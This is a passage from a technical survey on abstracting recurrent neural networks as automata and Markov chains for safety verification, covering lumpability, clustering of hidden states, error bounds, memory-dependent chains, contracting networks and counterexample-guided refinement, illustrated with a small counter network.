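*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of a survey of recurrent networks as state machines, gives the conditions for a network to behave as an automaton. The regions of hidden space that correspond to different automaton states must not overlap, and every vector in a region must produce the output of that region's state. For every token, the network must map each region entirely into the region of the automaton's next state.

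If tokens are independent, such a partition is lumpable, because every vector in region A has the same probability of moving to region B. That probability is the total probability of the tokens that lead from A to B. The partition is lumpable for any token distribution, so a new distribution requires no new data. In the counter network, the regions are {0}, {1}, {2} and {3}. Changing the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.9 in this four-state model gives exactly 0.729.

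Lumpability alone does not offer this protection. Suppose token a leads from state i to cluster A and from state j to cluster B, and token b does the reverse. If the two tokens are equally likely, i and j both move to A with probability 0.5, so merging them meets Kemeny and Snell's condition. If a has probability 0.9, i moves to A with probability 0.9 and j with probability 0.1, so merging them fails the condition. A partition can thus be lumpable under the input distribution of the sample but not under the distribution the model receives in use.

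Automata theory also determines which vectors can share a state. Two strings are Nerode equivalent if, for every continuation, the extended strings are either both accepted or both rejected. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk recalls, states that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite. Such languages are called regular, and the smallest automaton has one state per class. For the counter network, the strings a and aa are not equivalent, because adding another a makes the network fail on the second but not the first. No automaton for "fails on aaa" can therefore merge their hidden states, h = 1 and h = 2.

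### Tests of the clustering hypothesis

Methods that cluster hidden vectors assume that the hidden vectors of a trained recurrent network form clusters of vectors with similar meaning. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clustering hypothesis and tests it on regular languages, where the true automaton is available for comparison.

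They trained 1,416 networks of four types on 59 languages, 54 of them from randomly generated machines with up to 12 states, and kept the 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy. They ran the validation words through each network and the true automaton side by side, labeling each hidden vector with the automaton's corresponding state. They then clustered the vectors without using the labels and measured each cluster's ambiguity, an entropy that is 0 if all the cluster's vectors have the same label and 1 if they are spread evenly over all labels.

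With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, k-means reached zero ambiguity for 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, was 0.018, and the worst case was 0.67. By the same measure, the partition of the counter network into Z, M and U has an ambiguity of about 0.18 on fair-coin runs to failure. Mean shift, another clustering method, reached zero ambiguity for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, partly because it did so little grouping, producing up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors.

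Logistic regression trained on the state labels separated the automaton states perfectly for 91% of the networks. The hidden vectors therefore usually contain the state information, and the difficulty is finding it without labels. Networks with ReLU units, like the counter network, had the highest ambiguity on average. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that one cannot rely on the hypothesis alone in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving.

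Zero ambiguity does not make the k-means clusters lumpable either. With so many centres, one automaton state usually occupies several clusters, and vectors from one cluster can continue into different clusters of the next automaton state. Splitting a cluster can even destroy lumpability. For example, the partition with all states in one cluster is trivially lumpable, but the finer partition into Z, M and U is not. Merging equivalent clusters solves the problem. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues extracted from the perfect clusterings had more states than necessary, and standard minimisation reduced them to the true automata.

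An earlier study found less agreement between hidden vectors and automaton states. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, trained networks on about 500 regular languages and looked for a function that maps hidden vectors to states of the smallest automaton. The function's accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Accuracy rose when they let the function map to "superstates", each merging a few automaton states. In one six-state example, the network's vectors for two of the states were mixed together.

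Training may explain part of the difference. Muškardin and colleagues trained until a network made no errors on the validation data for three consecutive passes, whereas Michalenko and colleagues required only a threshold accuracy. A superstate is a cluster like M that contains states with different futures. An automaton over superstates accepts more strings than the original, and Michalenko and colleagues found that with high probability it accepts what the network accepts. Such an automaton can help show that something cannot happen, but it does not give the right transition probabilities.

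### Kolen's objection and the replies to it

A more basic objection is that the extracted states may come from the partition rather than the network. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) raises it against methods that extract finite automata by clustering hidden vectors. Kolen starts from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs. Clustering instead groups vectors by distance, and in some networks even arbitrarily small clusters contain vectors that produce different outputs for some future input.

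His example is a three-unit network whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started 1,000 copies from points within a radius of 0.01. By the seventh step the copies lay on both sides of the boundary between the outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one characteristic of chaos.

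One of his simpler systems doubles a number x between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the integer part. An observer writes A, B or C according to which third of the interval x is in. The points 0.1 and 0.2 are both in A, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is still in A, while 0.2 moves to 0.4, which is in B. The letters look random, although the rule is deterministic. A finer partition only delays this separation, because two points 0.001 apart are about half the interval apart after nine steps.

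This system is also weakly lumpable. If the starting point is uniformly random, the letters form an exact Markov chain in which each letter has two possible successors with probability 1/2 each. The randomness comes entirely from the unknown starting point, so the chain's probabilities are wrong when the starting point is known.

The other half of Kolen's argument uses a point that moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer notes at regular intervals whether it is in the left or right half. The sequences from many such points with different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise but a context-free grammar can describe. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language needs a more powerful kind of grammar. The motion is the same in both cases, so the apparent complexity depends on how the observer divides the space.

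Kolen raised a related doubt in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994). He fed strings from a small artificial grammar to an untrained network with two state units and random weights. Its hidden vectors clustered by the last two symbols, because each symbol's map shrinks the state space and the most recent symbols therefore largely fix the position. The last two symbols also determine the state of this grammar, so the clusters looked as if the network had learned it. Clusters in hidden space are thus weak evidence that a network has learned an automaton.

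Some of this is less damaging for safety analysis than for the study of what networks learn. An analyst who wants a failure probability chooses a partition that puts the failure states in their own cluster. The partition must be lumpable, but it need not match how the network itself divides the space. Sensitivity to initial conditions is a more serious problem because it is one reason partitions fail to be lumpable at any resolution.

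A theorem limits the scope of that problem. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation that withstands small disturbances, it must organise its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. The right regions are therefore real features of such a network, but the theorem does not guarantee that a particular clustering algorithm will find them.

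Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, show that arbitrarily small noise reduces the computational power of discrete-time analog systems to that of finite automata. Casey had stated a similar corollary for noisy recurrent networks, and his *Correction to Proof* (1998) replaced its faulty proof. Neither result ensures that the automaton is small enough to check.

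Muškardin and colleagues partly resolve the doubt about untrained networks. They tracked ambiguity during training for three network types and found that it fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Clusters therefore match automaton states better as a network learns, even if some clustering exists before training. When a network stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, its ambiguity also stayed constant, so the vectors did not drift apart as in Kolen's chaotic example.

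Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, grouped hidden vectors by their future behaviour instead of by distance. Their procedure starts with two regions, the hidden vectors that the network accepts and those it rejects. In each round it splits any region whose vectors go to different regions on the same token. It stops when every region leads to exactly one region for each token, and they prove that the resulting automaton matches the network exactly.

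On the counter network, the procedure starts with {0, 1, 2} and {3}. Token a leads from 2 to 3 but keeps 0 and 1 among the safe states, so the first round splits off {2}. The next round separates 0 and 1, because a leads from 0 to 1 but from 1 to 2. No region then needs splitting, and the result is the exact four-state model.

They applied a numerical version, with hidden space rounded to a grid, to networks with two hidden units trained on seven small languages. If the automaton kept growing on a finer grid, they took the network to have no finite equivalent:

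- One network gave an automaton with 2,564 states after 371 training passes. One pass later, after the weights had moved by only 0.004, the procedure stopped at four states, the smallest possible number.
- Another network's hidden vectors were scattered points without visible clusters, yet the procedure found a seven-state automaton.
- Three of the seven networks still had no finite equivalent after 10,000 training passes.

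An exact finite model therefore doesn't require visible clusters, and even a network that classifies all its training strings correctly may have no such model. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) had observed that networks can become true finite automata with sufficiently long training, but the three exceptions show that this doesn't always happen. Blair and Pollack stress that their grid computations are strong evidence, not proof, and they don't claim that the computations are efficient for larger networks.

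Later extraction methods kept the idea of splitting by behaviour. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, argues that clusters should be functionally rather than spatially coherent. His algorithm, CrySSMEx, starts with a coarse model and refines the partition, usually until the extracted machine is deterministic. For chaotic systems it returns an approximate stochastic machine. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* uses a variant of the algorithm to extract machines from a network trained to predict language. CrySSMEx works only from recorded runs, so a partition that is deterministic on those runs can still merge two hidden vectors that behave differently on a string missing from the sample.

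## Error bounds, longer memory and contracting networks

A trained network rarely meets Kemeny and Snell's condition exactly, but it can come close. Askarian, Xu and Faragó (2018), in *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate*, call a partition ε-lumpable if any two states in the same cluster have probabilities of moving into any given cluster that differ by at most ε. For the counter network with clusters Z, M and U, ε is 1/2, the difference between h = 1 and h = 2 in the chance of moving to U. When ε is small, we can bound how far a counted chain can be from the network.

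### How the error grows with each token

For a concrete state i in cluster A, define the one-step mismatch as

d_i = Σ |p_i(B) − P̂(A→B)|, summed over all clusters B.

Such a sum of absolute differences is called an L1 distance. Let d be the largest d_i among all states the network can reach. Let e_k be the L1 distance between the true cluster probabilities and the chain's after k tokens.

Suppose the network is in state i with probability q_i after k tokens. The true probability of cluster B one token later is then Σ q_i · p_i(B). Replacing every p_i(B) with the chain's P̂(A→B) changes these probabilities by at most Σ q_i · d_i in total, which is at most d. After the replacement, the chain's transition step acts on the true cluster probabilities, while the chain itself applies the same step to its own probabilities. These were e_k apart before the step. The step cannot increase that distance,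 because it only spreads each difference over the next clusters with weights that add up to 1. Hence

e_(k+1) ≤ e_k + d.

The network and the chain start in the same cluster, so e_0 = 0 and e_k ≤ k · d.

Half of e_k is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of clusters. It therefore bounds the error in the probability of being in U. The analysis stops a run when it reaches U, so the probability of being in U is also the probability of failure within k tokens.

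For the chain counted on fair-coin runs to failure, the mismatch at h = 0 is zero. In cluster M it is not:

| From | to Z | to M | to U | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted chain, M | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | |
| Network, h = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Network, h = 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

So d = 2/3, and after three tokens the bound on e_k is 2. The bound on the total variation distance is then 1, which holds for any two distributions, so it is uninformative. The actual total variation distance is 0.042, and the chain's failure probability is 0.028 too high.

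Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, prove a tighter version. They spread the chain's probability for each cluster over the cluster's states in fixed proportions, then compare the models state by state. For M, the proportions could be 2/3 on h = 1 and 1/3 on h = 2. The mismatch is then 1/3 for Z and 4/9 for M. At every step they add these mismatches, weighted by the chain's probability of being in each cluster, so a badly matched cluster adds little to the bound if the chain seldom visits it.

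| Tokens read | Actual total variation distance | Bound from the worst state | Bound of Michel and Siegle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.537 |
| 5 | 0.027 | above 1 | 0.850 |
| 7 | 0.016 | above 1 | above 1 |

The tighter bound lasts until the sixth token. It also requires the full table of transitions between concrete states, which nobody has for a network with real-valued hidden vectors.

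Both bounds can be exact. A run that starts at h = 2 has an L1 error of exactly 2/3 after one token. Michel and Siegle prove that, for any fixed chain and proportions with a nonzero mismatch, some starting distribution reaches their bound in the first step. The bounds are loose on the counter network because they depend only on the size of the mismatch and so cannot account for errors that cancel.

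The worst-state bound can show that a failure probability over 1,000 tokens is within 0.01 of the chain's value only if 1,000 · d/2 ≤ 0.01, so d can be at most 0.00002. Every state in a cluster must then match the chain's probabilities almost exactly.

### When old errors fade

For some chains the bound levels off. Let ρ be the largest total variation distance between the next-step distributions of any two clusters. Each transition step multiplies an existing error by at most ρ, so the recursion becomes e_(k+1) ≤ ρ · e_k + d. If ρ is below 1, e_k never exceeds d/(1 − ρ). With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the L1 error stays below 0.02 for runs of any length.

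This does not help with the counter network. After U the next cluster is always U, and after Z it never is, so ρ = 1. The problem is common in failure analysis, because a run that has failed stays failed, regardless of the transitions from the other clusters.

Askarian and colleagues use an inequality of this type to bound how far the cluster probabilities at a given step can be from their long-run values. Their theorem assumes that the chain can reach every state from every other state, which rules out a failure state that a run never leaves. With m clusters, it also requires ρ + εm/2 to be less than 1, where ρ is now computed from the smallest transition probabilities in each cluster. For 1,000 clusters, ε must therefore be less than 0.002.

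### The worst state may be missing from the sample

If the input model is known, an analyst can compute the mismatch of a recorded hidden vector exactly, with no sampling error. The analyst runs the network from that vector once for each token, then adds the probabilities of the tokens that lead into the same cluster B to get p_i(B). But d is a maximum over all reachable vectors, so the recorded ones give only a lower bound on it.

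Suppose no recorded string contains aa. The recorded vectors are then h = 0 and h = 1, and the transition probabilities computed from them give a chain that moves from M to Z with probability 1/2 and stays in M with probability 1/2. Both recorded states match this chain, so the measured mismatch is 0. The chain never reaches U, and a bound based on the measured mismatch would put the failure probability at zero. But the true mismatch at the unrecorded state h = 2 is 1.

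In this example, the analyst could add the new vector h = 2, which token a produces from h = 1, and continue until no new vectors appear. A network with many hidden units typically produces a new vector for almost every new string, so the search would not end. A random sample can bound how often a run reaches a state worse than the recorded ones, but not how much worse that state is. Bounding the true worst case requires a calculation over whole regions of hidden space, or a property of the network that holds everywhere, such as the contraction described below.

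### Chains whose state is a history

One can use the order in which the network visited the clusters instead of dividing M into smaller clusters. A memory-ℓ chain is a Markov chain whose state is the last ℓ clusters visited. Its transition probabilities are again frequencies. For ℓ = 2, the estimated probability that B follows AC is the number of times ACB occurs in the data divided by the number of times AC occurs with another cluster after it.

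With ℓ = 2, the pairs determine the hidden state of the counter network completely:

| Last two clusters | Hidden state | next Z | next M | next U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZ or MZ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ZM | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| MM | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The chain's only path to failure within three tokens is ZMMU, which has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8, the correct value. The chain no longer has any abstraction error, so with unlimited data it would give the exact failure probability for any number of tokens. Estimating from the string aababaaa alone gives 2/3 instead of 1/2 for the step from ZM to M, which is ordinary sampling error. Each pair stands for a single hidden state, so an analyst can also adjust the chain to a new token distribution by reweighting. When a has probability 0.9, the reweighted chain gives a failure probability of 0.729 within three tokens, whereas the chain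 over single clusters gave 0.459.

The required memory depends on the network and on the partition. If the network failed after four a's in a row and M contained 1, 2 and 3, the pair MM could correspond to h = 2 or h = 3, so an exact chain would need the last three clusters. In general, if the network fails after n a's in a row and M contains 1 to n − 1, an exact chain needs the last n − 1 clusters.

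### Spurious words, missing words and ignorance

In *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022) build such chains for systems that they can only sample. They call a sequence of clusters a word, so a spurious behaviour is a spurious word. The opposite fault is a missing word, which the system can produce but the chain cannot.

Their opening example is a deterministic system with two regions, X and Y. Some points of X stay in X, and the others jump onto a single line inside Y. Points on the line return to X, and all other points of Y stay in Y. A chain with one state per region has the spurious word XYY, because in the system every jump from X to Y leads straight back to X. It also lacks the word XYX, because a randomly chosen point of Y has probability zero of lying on the line, so sampling never records a step from Y to X. A memory-2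 chain has a separate state for XY, and its words are exactly those of the system.

The chain is random although the system is deterministic. Banse and colleagues describe this as turning epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something, into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. For example, the probability of 1/3 estimated from the counts for M to U under token a reflects a mixture of h = 1 and h = 2, but the chain treats each such transition as a fresh random draw. That probability does not apply to someone who knows the hidden state or chooses the inputs.

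Their procedure builds chains with memory 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when a new chain is close enough to the earlier ones. The distance between two models over a horizon of h steps is the probability that each gives to words the other cannot produce, summed over the two models. For the counter network and its memory-1 chain, the spurious words over three tokens are ZMUU, ZZMU and ZMMM, with probabilities 1/12, 1/24 and 1/18, so the distance is 13/72, or about 0.18.

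This distance ignores errors in the probabilities of words that both models can produce. For example, the chain gives ZMMU a probability of 1/36 and the network gives it 1/8, but this difference adds nothing to the distance. Banse and colleagues prove that a chain whose memory equals the horizon is at distance zero from the system, but this guarantees only that the two allow the same words over that horizon.

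The stopping rule is an acknowledged heuristic and can fail. For example, a system might store three random bits and repeat them in order forever, as in 011011011. All pairs and all triples of bits are equally likely, so the memory-1 and memory-2 chains look like fair coin tosses. The distance between them is therefore zero and the procedure stops, although a memory-3 chain would predict every bit from the fourth on.

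Their convergence theorem applies to deterministic systems under four assumptions:

- The transition function is continuous.
- The state space is compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded.
- The system is observable, meaning that two runs that produce the same outputs for ever must come arbitrarily close to each other.
- The transition probabilities and the starting distribution of the chain are exactly known.

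The memory-ℓ chain then behaves exactly like the original system with a random disturbance of its state at every step, and the maximum size of the disturbance goes to zero as ℓ grows. The proof groups together states that share the same last ℓ outputs. Observability and compactness make these sets shrink to points. In each set, the exact counts describe a fixed long-run mixture of states, and replacing the true state with a random one from that mixture moves it by at most the diameter of the set.

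The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how large ℓ must be. It also doesn't bound the error in a failure probability, because a tiny disturbance can push a system resting at the edge of the failure region into it. Nor does it cover a network that reads random tokens, since such a network is not deterministic. Banse and colleagues leave stochastic systems, the effect of finite samples and the use of the theorem for verification to future work.

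They tested the method on two examples. One is a point that moves round a circle by a fixed irrational fraction of a turn, much like the system in Kolen's argument, and is observed through two regions. The other is a system in the plane where a fair coin toss at each step selects either a rotation by 30 degrees or a map that stretches one direction by 2% and halves the other. In both, the distance between successive chains fell as the memory grew, and so did the distance to a chain with much longer memory. The theorem does not cover the coin-tossing system, so that result is encouraging but only empirical.

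### Memory for systems with randomness

In a deterministic system, longer memory amounts to a finer partition, because one can divide each cluster by where its states go next. This doesn't work in a stochastic system, where the same state can go to different clusters. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the last ℓ concrete states as one larger state.

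A transfer operator maps the state's current distribution to its distribution one step later. For the four-state counter network, it is the table of transition probabilities. For a continuous state, it acts on probability densities. The memory-ℓ chain approximates this operator for the larger states. It averages the density within each sequence of clusters, applies the operator, and averages again. The averaging causes the abstraction error because it discards the state's position within its cluster.

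The averages use the proportions of the invariant measure, the distribution that one step of the system leaves unchanged. Banse and colleagues assume that there is exactly one such measure and that the system converges to it. They also assume that every sequence of ℓ clusters has positive probability under it, and that the slowest modes of convergence have real rates. Under these assumptions they prove two limits on the total variation distance between the true distribution after k steps and the chain's. With n = k − ℓ + 1, they are

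- growing bound: t + (m·λ·δ + r) · (1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ) · v
- shrinking bound: λ^n · v

Here t is the error in the starting distribution, and v ≥ 1 measures how far the start is from the invariant measure. The slowest mode of convergence shrinks by the factor λ at each step. The analyst singles out the m slowest modes. The largest error from averaging one of them is δ, and r limits the rates of all the others. The smaller of the two bounds applies. The growing bound adds up the errors of successive steps. The shrinking bound holds because the system and the chain both approach the invariant measure, so the difference between them eventually disappears.

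Banse and colleagues report that their bounds often exceed 1. This is plausible given their example, a two-dimensional linear system with Gaussian noise. Its slowest mode is multiplied by 0.995 at each step, so the shrinking bound is still at least 0.6 after 100 steps.

The bounds are also hard to apply to failure probabilities, because they concern where the system is at step k, not whether it has failed by then. Normally one bridges this gap by keeping failed runs in the failure state, but for the counter network all probability then ends up in U. The invariant measure gives every other cluster probability zero, so the starting state has no density with respect to it and v does not exist. The method is therefore better suited to systems that run indefinitely than to estimating the probability of a first failure.

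In the experiments, the chains' actual errors were smaller than the bounds. With 25 clusters, raising the memory from 1 to 2 and then 3 reduced the error at most of the 100 horizons. As the horizon grew, the error first rose and then fell, consistent with the two bounds. A second test compared a chain with 729 clusters and memory 1 to a chain with 81 clusters and memory 2. Both need 531,441 transition probabilities (729² = 81³), and the chain with memory 2 was more accurate.

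Two things limit how far that comparison generalises. The chains are estimated from a single trajectory of 100,000 steps, fewer than there are probabilities to estimate, so sampling error may explain part of the difference. The additional clusters also all divide the range from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, but the first coordinate is outside that range about 70% of the time in the long run. A grid with clusters elsewhere could have narrowed the gap.

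### Contracting networks

For some networks, a short input history limits the hidden state wherever the run started. Consider the one-unit network

h' = 0.5h + 0.5x, starting from h = 0,

where x is 1 for token a and 0 for token b. The hidden state stays between 0 and 1, and every token halves the influence of everything before it. After the tokens a, a, b, the state is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0 plus one eighth of its earlier value, so it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. In general, knowing the last ℓ tokens fixes h to within 2^(−ℓ).

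Such a network is a contraction. When two copies in different states read the same token, the distance between their states falls to at most c times its previous value, for a fixed c < 1 (here 0.5). After they read the same ℓ tokens, the distance is at most c^ℓ times its initial value.

This gives a sound bound on probabilities. Suppose the network is unsafe when h ≥ 0.9, and each token is a or b according to an independent fair coin toss. The last three tokens determine h to within 1/8, and the network can be unsafe only after aaa, when h is between 0.875 and 1. The probability of being unsafe at any step from the third on is therefore between 0 and 0.125. With the last ten tokens, 102 of the 1,024 histories are certainly unsafe and one is undecided, so the probability is between 0.0996 and 0.1006. These bounds hold for every hidden state, whether or not it occurs in a sample.

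Contraction also bounds the worst-case mismatch when the network chooses its own tokens. Suppose the network writes a with probability g(h), and g never changes by more than h does. Two states with the same last ℓ tokens then give a probabilities that differ by at most 2^(−ℓ). Consider a chain over histories of ℓ tokens, where the probability of a after each history is the value of g at some point in that history's interval. The one-step mismatch is at most 2 · 2^(−ℓ), and the total variation distance after k tokens is at most k · 2^(−ℓ). For an error of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, ℓ = 17 is enough and gives 131,072 histories. The chain and the bound are derived from the network's formula, without any counting.

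Hammer and Tiño (2003) prove in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that a recurrent network with small weights and a squashing activation function, which compresses any number into a bounded range, is a contraction. They also prove that a definite memory machine, whose output depends only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs, can approximate any contracting network as closely as desired on inputs of any length, and that a contracting network can simulate any definite memory machine.

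Since training often starts from small weights, the result is also relevant to Kolen's untrained network, whose hidden vectors clustered by the last two symbols. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that clusters in networks with small initial weights correspond to contexts of recent symbols, and extracted Markov models with variable memory from them. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this as a bias towards Markov models that exists before any training.

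Contraction limits what a network can compute. A contracting network gradually loses the distinction between two pasts, so it cannot reliably store a single bit, such as whether the first token was *a*, indefinitely. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) points out that contractive reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while only the output layer learns, cannot implement every finite state machine, unlike general recurrent networks.

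Tasks that require long memory therefore favor networks that contract slowly or not at all. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024) associate long fading memory with dynamics close to the transition between stability and instability. With c = 0.99, an initial difference takes 459 tokens to shrink to 1% of its size, and no computer could enumerate all histories of that length.

Contraction is sufficient for a short memory but not necessary. The counter network is not contracting, since W = 1 and two copies that start at h = 0 and h = 1 stay one apart while both read a's. A memory of two clusters is still enough, because the run stops at 3 and token b returns every earlier state to 0.

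### The number of histories

With n clusters and a memory of length ℓ, there are up to n^ℓ histories and n^(ℓ+1) transition probabilities. The coarsest grid that Du and colleagues used on their speech recogniser has 26 clusters, so a memory of two gives up to 676 histories and a memory of five gives up to 11.9 million. Longer memory therefore increases the sampling error, just as smaller clusters do.

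The number of token histories grows even faster. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion histories of length two, each with 50,000 possible next tokens, which makes 1.25 × 10^14 probabilities. A bound has to cover even the nonsensical pairs unless the input model rules them out, because a user can put any pair in a prompt.

Two tokens of context would not be enough for a transformer anyway. A Markov chain whose states are full context windows represents the transformer exactly, as in the construction of Zekri and colleagues. But shortening the window introduces an error that no contraction property bounds, because attention can give a token at the start of a long prompt as much weight as the latest one.

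One way to save states is to lengthen the memory only where it makes a difference. Banse, Romao and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric*, start with one state per cluster, try splitting each state according to the next output, keep the split that changes the chain most, and repeat. They measure the change by comparing the probabilities of whole words, so two chains with the same possible words but different probabilities no longer count as equal. For the counter network, the same idea applied to past clusters would split only M, into ZM and MM, and give the exact model with four states.

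They also prove that every word the system produces with positive probability appears in their chain, whichever states they have split. The proof covers deterministic systems with an invertible transition function and requires that no region of positive probability ever moves onto a set of probability zero, such as the line inside Y. It also assumes exact transition probabilities, because a finite sample can miss a rare step. Under these conditions, a failure that the chain cannot reach has probability zero in the system, even if the chain assigns the wrong probabilities to words.

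## Nondeterministic abstractions and the properties they preserve

A chain estimated from counts can miss a failure if the sample lacks one rare step. To learn only whether a failure can happen, one can drop the frequencies and derive the possible steps from the network's formula. The result is a nondeterministic abstraction, a finite model that lists the possible next clusters for each cluster without their probabilities.

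### Edges between clusters

Cluster C has an edge to cluster D if at least one concrete state in C moves into D on at least one allowed token:

C → D if f(h, x) is in D for some h in C and some allowed token x.

The abstraction starts in the cluster that contains the network's initial state. If both tokens are allowed, the counter network has these edges:

| Cluster | Token a | Token b | Edges to |
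|---|---|---|---|
| Z = {0} | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | Z, M |
| M = {1, 2} | 1 → 2, 2 → 3 | 1 → 0, 2 → 0 | Z, M, U |
| U = {3} | run has stopped | run has stopped | U |

The construction comes from Clarke, Grumberg and Long's *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994). They used it on programs and circuits with finite but very large state spaces, and they call the model with exactly these edges the minimal abstraction. The minimal abstraction often takes too much computation to construct, but a model with additional edges is also sound. Clarke, Grumberg and Long therefore evaluate each operation of the program directly on clusters, which can add edges but never removes any. With such methods they checked a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states.

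For a network with real-valued hidden states, "some h in C" ranges over infinitely many vectors. We can still compute the edges for the contracting network h' = 0.5h + 0.5x. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four cells of width 1/4. Token a maps the cell from 0 to 1/4 onto the range from 1/2 to 5/8, which lies inside the third cell. Because f increases with h, the images of a cell's two endpoints enclose the images of all points between them. Eight such calculations, one per cell and token, give every edge. Each cell has exactly one successor per token, and a run from h = 0 can enter the top cell only after two a's in a row. These results hold for every real number in the cells, whether or not it appears in any data. With hundreds of hidden units, the endpoints are no longer enough, and the next section covers ways to enclose the image of a cell.

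### Why every run of the network is in the abstraction

The proof uses a simulation relation, which pairs concrete states with clusters under two conditions:

- The initial concrete state is paired with the initial cluster.
- If h is paired with C and the network can move from h to h', then C has an edge to some cluster paired with h'.

Here each concrete state is paired with the cluster that contains it. For any run h_0, h_1, …, h_n of the network, let A_k be the cluster that contains h_k. The claim is that A_0, A_1, …, A_n is a path in the abstraction.

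For n = 0 the path consists only of A_0, the initial cluster. Now suppose that A_0, …, A_k is a path. The network moved from h_k in A_k to h_(k+1) in A_(k+1) on some allowed token, so by definition there is an edge from A_k to A_(k+1). Adding this edge extends the path by one step, which completes the induction.

The argument doesn't use frequencies, a token distribution or lumpability. No single transition probability can describe the cluster M, but the abstraction handles it by keeping all three of its possible successors.

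The converse fails because the abstraction also has spurious behaviours, such as the path ZMU. The abstraction includes this path because M has an edge to U, but that edge starts at h = 2 and the network always enters M at h = 1.

### Which properties carry over

Linear temporal logic describes single runs with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". If a formula in this logic holds on every path of the abstraction, it holds on every run of the network, because each run's sequence of clusters is one of those paths. Clarke, Grumberg and Long prove this for a larger logic, ∀CTL*, which can also express properties of all possible continuations from a given point in a run. Each edge corresponds to one token, so properties with a limit on the number of tokens carry over too.

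The formula must have the same truth value for every state in a cluster. If k-means puts h = 2 and h = 3 in the same cluster, as the optimal three-cluster solution for the counter network does, "safe" is true for one and false for the other. An analyst can still get a sound verdict on safety by treating the whole cluster as unsafe, but this produces more false alarms.

In the counter network, Z has no edge to U, so the coarse abstraction proves that no run fails on the first token. It cannot exclude failure within two tokens because of the path ZMU. If we split M into {1} and {2}, the edges become:

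- Z to Z and {1}
- {1} to Z and {2}
- {2} to Z and U

The shortest path to U now has three steps, so the four-state abstraction proves that no string of two tokens makes the network fail.

A property that fails on the abstraction may still hold for the network, since the path that violates it may be spurious. For the same reason, a statement that some run does something can be true of the abstraction but false of the network. For example, "Some run fails within two tokens" is true of the coarse abstraction and false of the network. Clarke, Grumberg and Long point out that an added edge can hide a deadlock, a situation in which a system has no next step. They therefore require a proof of the stronger property that the system always makes progress. In a footnote, one of them adds that people should want to prove this property anyway.

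An abstraction whose paths correspond exactly to the runs of the original, such as the four-state model of the counter network, also preserves statements that some run has a given property. But according to Clarke, Grumberg and Long, requiring exactness generally allows too little simplification to be very useful for large systems.

Nondeterministic abstractions preserve almost nothing about probabilities except whether they are 0 or 1. The edges are the same whether token a has probability 0.01 or 0.99, while the chance of failure within three tokens changes from one in a million to 0.97. If no path reaches U within n steps, the probability of failure within n tokens is exactly 0 for every token distribution. If some paths reach U within n steps and others don't, the abstraction doesn't bound the probability. Checking a requirement such as "below 1%" then requires edges with probability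 bounds, as in an interval MDP.

The guarantee also depends on which tokens are allowed. Suppose the source never sends three a's in a row, so the network cannot fail. Each token is still allowed at some point, so the four-state model keeps its edge from {2} to U. The model is sound, but it still has a path to a failure that cannot happen. The analyst can remove this false alarm by including the source's memory, here the number of consecutive a's it has just sent, in the finite model's state.

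### Refining the clusters from a spurious counterexample

Splitting M required knowing where to divide it. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), automate this choice with a loop. A model checker tests the property on the abstraction and, if the property fails, returns a violating path, called a counterexample. The algorithm then follows this path through the original system, keeping only the concrete states that a real run could occupy at each step. If any states remain at the end, the original system also violates the property. If the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the algorithm splits the last cluster that still had a reachable state, then repeats the check.

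Take the property "no failure within two tokens" and the counterexample ZMU:

1. The run starts in Z, so the set is {0}.
2. From 0 the network can enter M only at 1, so the set is {1}.
3. From 1 the network moves to 0 or 2. Neither is in U, so the set is empty.

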